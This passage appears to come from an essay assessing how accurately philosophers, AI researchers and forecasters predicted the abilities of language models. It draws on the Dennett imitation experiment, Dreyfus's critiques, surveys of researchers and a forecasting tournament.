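4. Discard answers that are too short or that contain the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", and keep the first four that remain, however good or bad they are.
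5. Make the quotation marks and dashes uniform, so that nobody can use them as clues.
6. Show people all five answers and ask which one is Dennett's.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser expected experts on Dennett to be right at least 80% of the time on average, compared with 20% for someone guessing. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022) reported the scores of all 425 participants.

| Group | People | Average score | Share correct |
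|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 24% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 51% |

No expert got all ten right, and only one got nine. On free will, 11 of the 25 chose one of the model's answers, which began by distinguishing different types of freedom. Philosophers who, like Dennett, think free will can exist even if every event has a cause commonly draw such distinctions. On whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, 11 chose an answer that mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose work Dennett often cited. Dennett's own answer ended by recommending the old-fashioned method of having a baby, and only five experts chose it.

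Schwitzgebel stresses that the experiment was not a Turing test, and he has no doubt that experts would soon have told GPT-3 from Dennett if they could have asked further questions. The experts also rated Dennett's answers as clearly more like him, at 3.5 on a five-point scale against 2.3 for the model's. Dennett's own answers made the task harder. Some readers found them short and odder than anything in his books, and he later wished he had added a sentence to his answer about robots.

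The experiment is, however, a cleaner test of forecasting than anything in the table, because the prediction was numerical and made beforehand. Two philosophers who had worked closely with GPT-3 underestimated the model, and their prediction was off by 29 percentage points. In a comment under the same post, Schwitzgebel guessed that it would start to be reasonable to wonder about the moral status of machines "maybe in the next couple of decades". Four years later, Anthropic and the head of Microsoft's AI division were publicly arguing about the question.

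### Dreyfus and the optimists

Hubert Dreyfus, whom Vallor held up as an example to the field, has the longest record of predictions about AI of any philosopher. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965) starts from a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.

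Dreyfus answered with the results so far. In 1960, a chess program that Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Nine years after the first program beat a weak player, no program could play even decent amateur chess. One expert had praised a machine for finding a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which he thought the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. In chess, problem solving and translation, he found quick early success followed by unexpected difficulties.

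Simon's predictions were about thirty years too early. A program solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Dreyfus was right that the predictions wouldn't come true within ten years, but he also divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that only two of them could be programmed. He thought progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain. In 1967 he lost to a chess program called Mac Hack, and then complained that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess.

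In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) called AI based on facts and rules a failure, though he granted that nobody had proved it impossible. He described his work since 1965 as a series of attempts to justify an intuition he got from reading Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein. At one stage he and his brother had suggested, unconvincingly by his own account, that the brain might store situations as holograms. By 1992 he had a better answer in neural networks, because they learn from examples and need no rules relating one feature of a situation to another.

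GPT-3 is a neural network that runs on digital computers. Dreyfus was therefore right in 1965 about the method AI researchers used, but wrong that the remaining kinds of intelligence needed a different sort of machine. Bender and Koller were similarly wrong about sums.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared Dreyfus with the scientists who organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Several of them had designed computers or done fundamental work in information theory. Dreyfus had no such background, so anyone choosing between them at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group, but Dreyfus's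 predictions turned out to be more accurate.

Outsiders who make predictions about AI are usually wrong, so Armstrong and colleagues don't conclude that people should listen to philosophers. They also found no visible difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions of when AI would arrive. They think the experts of 1965 should have been less sure of themselves and watched whether Dreyfus's pattern of success and disappointment continued. That advice is sensible, but the pattern doesn't always hold. Chalmers expected much the same pattern after GPT-3, and progress continued instead.

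Armstrong and colleagues' method for claims like those in the "not testable" column is to look for a prediction in the intuitions behind an argument. The Chinese Room argument implies no prediction about behaviour, but Searle also thought that brains understand and programs don't. If understanding helps a system to behave as though it understands, then a team that builds a machine out of brain-like parts should succeed sooner than one that writes ordinary programs. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged it too early to tell whether this was right. The models that passed for people in the San Diego experiments are programs that run on ordinary chips, which counts against the prediction, although work on brain-like machines has received far less funding.

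They warn that authors may disown predictions drawn from their work in this way. Searle probably would, since the prediction depends on a premise his argument didn't need. Bender and Koller themselves made the prediction about sums, so their critics don't face this problem.

### Researchers and forecasters

AI researchers were also divided about GPT-3's successors. In mid-2022, Julian Michael, who had earlier written about the octopus argument, helped run a survey of researchers who study language processing. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. For a model that also had access to something like images,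 67% agreed.

The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and the answers suggest that respondents interpreted it differently. In the United States, 61% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some must believe that a model could learn to understand from text but that such tests couldn't show it. Americans were also heavily overrepresented, so the even split overall partly reflects who replied.

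Other questions in the survey were closer to forecasts. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, although respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues thought so. Half expected that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses. Many of the people building these models therefore agreed with the linguists who argued in 2020 that something essential was missing from them. Neither question is settled. The leading models of 2026 did need new kinds of training as well as scale, which supports those who doubted that scale would be enough, but explicit grammar contributed very little to them.

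AI researchers have also had to revise their forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would reach various milestones, and their combined estimate for writing a high-school essay was 2026. ChatGPT could do it in 2022. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined estimate gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Chalmers's "probably decades away" was therefore an ordinary opinion for 2020, and specialists' timelines have since shortened, continuing the trend he described.

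A forecasting tournament allows a stricter check because its questions had deadlines and its participants gave probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reviewed predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier questions about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and AI had done better than either group expected on the four results below.

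| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

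On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score works out at 0.95 and the experts' at 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Both groups underestimated progress on that question but overestimated it for hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for its 2024 price was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that extends the current trend, and even the participants' combined forecasts did not beat it.

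Chalmers looked at the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and asked, "who knows what we can expect from GPT-4 and beyond?" Though imprecise, this was a better guide to the next few years than any of the arguments that progress would stop short of some ability.

These comparisons can't show whether philosophers did worse than the other groups, because the tournament's organisers set its questions, while the philosophers chose their own and could avoid hard ones. Some philosophers, researchers and forecasters underestimated the models, but the forecasters' error was easier to correct. Someone who gives gold at the Olympiad a 2.3% chance can raise that figure when a model wins silver, as Google DeepMind's systems did in 2024. Vallor had given a reason why the next model would fail, so a better model cast doubt on her argument as well as her forecast.

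### Where the mistakes came from

Most of the failed claims treated one model's mistakes as the limit of a whole class of models. Bender and Koller generalized from five GPT-2 answers to every model trained only on text, and Vallor generalized from one GPT-3 essay to GPT-3's successor. A single model doesn't show how fast models are improving, and they were improving very fast. A longer record helps but doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Dreyfus had nine years of bad chess programs to go on and still thought computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

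GPT-3 could have done better on some of the questions it got wrong, most clearly Floridi and Chiriatti's shoe question. It also did poorly at judging whether one statement follows from another, but Askell suggested in the symposium that it might be able to do this and just not have understood the short prompt. Poor elicitation can't fully explain why the predictions were too low, though. Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 and gave it a prompt that suited the task, and they still expected too little of it.

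Vallor's forecast went wrong in another way, because she inferred how GPT-3's successor would behave from a claim about what understanding is. Even if that claim is right, it doesn't follow that the successor's essays will contradict themselves, unless writing a consistent essay requires understanding. Unlike many critics of AI, Vallor stated a premise of this kind, but her only evidence for it was that GPT-3 failed.

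Shevlin proposed another explanation, that relatively few philosophers had even a basic grasp of machine learning and that AI "may as well be literal magic for many of us". This may explain some of the vagueness, but not the failures in general. Bender, Koller, Marcus and Davis all knew the technical field well, and two of their four claims failed. Simon also had technical knowledge, and his prediction was off by thirty years.

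In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Daily Nous ran a second symposium, on the language models that had followed GPT-3. Zimmermann and Rini contributed again. Some contributors now gave advice, where the 2020 group had made forecasts. Zimmermann called her piece "Deploy Less Fast, Break Fewer Things", and Schwitzgebel argued that developers shouldn't create systems whose moral status is open to dispute, as he had in his post about Dennett. But the symposium still included flat denials. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane called her contribution "LLMs Cannot Be Scientists". Three years later a model disproved a conjecture of Erdős's, which few readers of that title would have expected, though part of Birhane's concern was responsibility, which no mathematical result can address.

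### Whether philosophers should forecast at all

A philosopher who writes that the next model will fail has made a forecast, and it can be judged as one. Philosophers could object that their job is to analyse concepts and test arguments, not to forecast. That is a good defence of Khoo, and of Floridi and Chiriatti when they write about intelligence. Their claims don't count as failures, because an analysis of understanding can be correct whatever chatbots do next.

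Philosophers also had an invitation from Askell, who wrote in the 2020 symposium that she would be "excited to see philosophers make predictions" about what models like GPT-3 could and couldn't do. She was especially interested in tasks that are easy for people but hard for models, such as simple reasoning. She also asked for a more precise account of understanding, with some way to tell which models have it. Philosophers are trained to give such accounts, and an account that includes a test leads almost automatically to predictions.

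Bender and Koller's appendix comes closest to what Askell wanted, even though its prediction failed. They named a task, doing sums, and said which systems could never do it and why, so when GPT-3 got the sums right, readers could tell which premise to doubt. Vallor could have made a similar prediction without changing her theory. For example, she could have said she was 80% sure that if someone asked OpenAI's next major model for ten essays on whether AI can be conscious, at least five would contradict themselves. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could have checked that in an afternoon.
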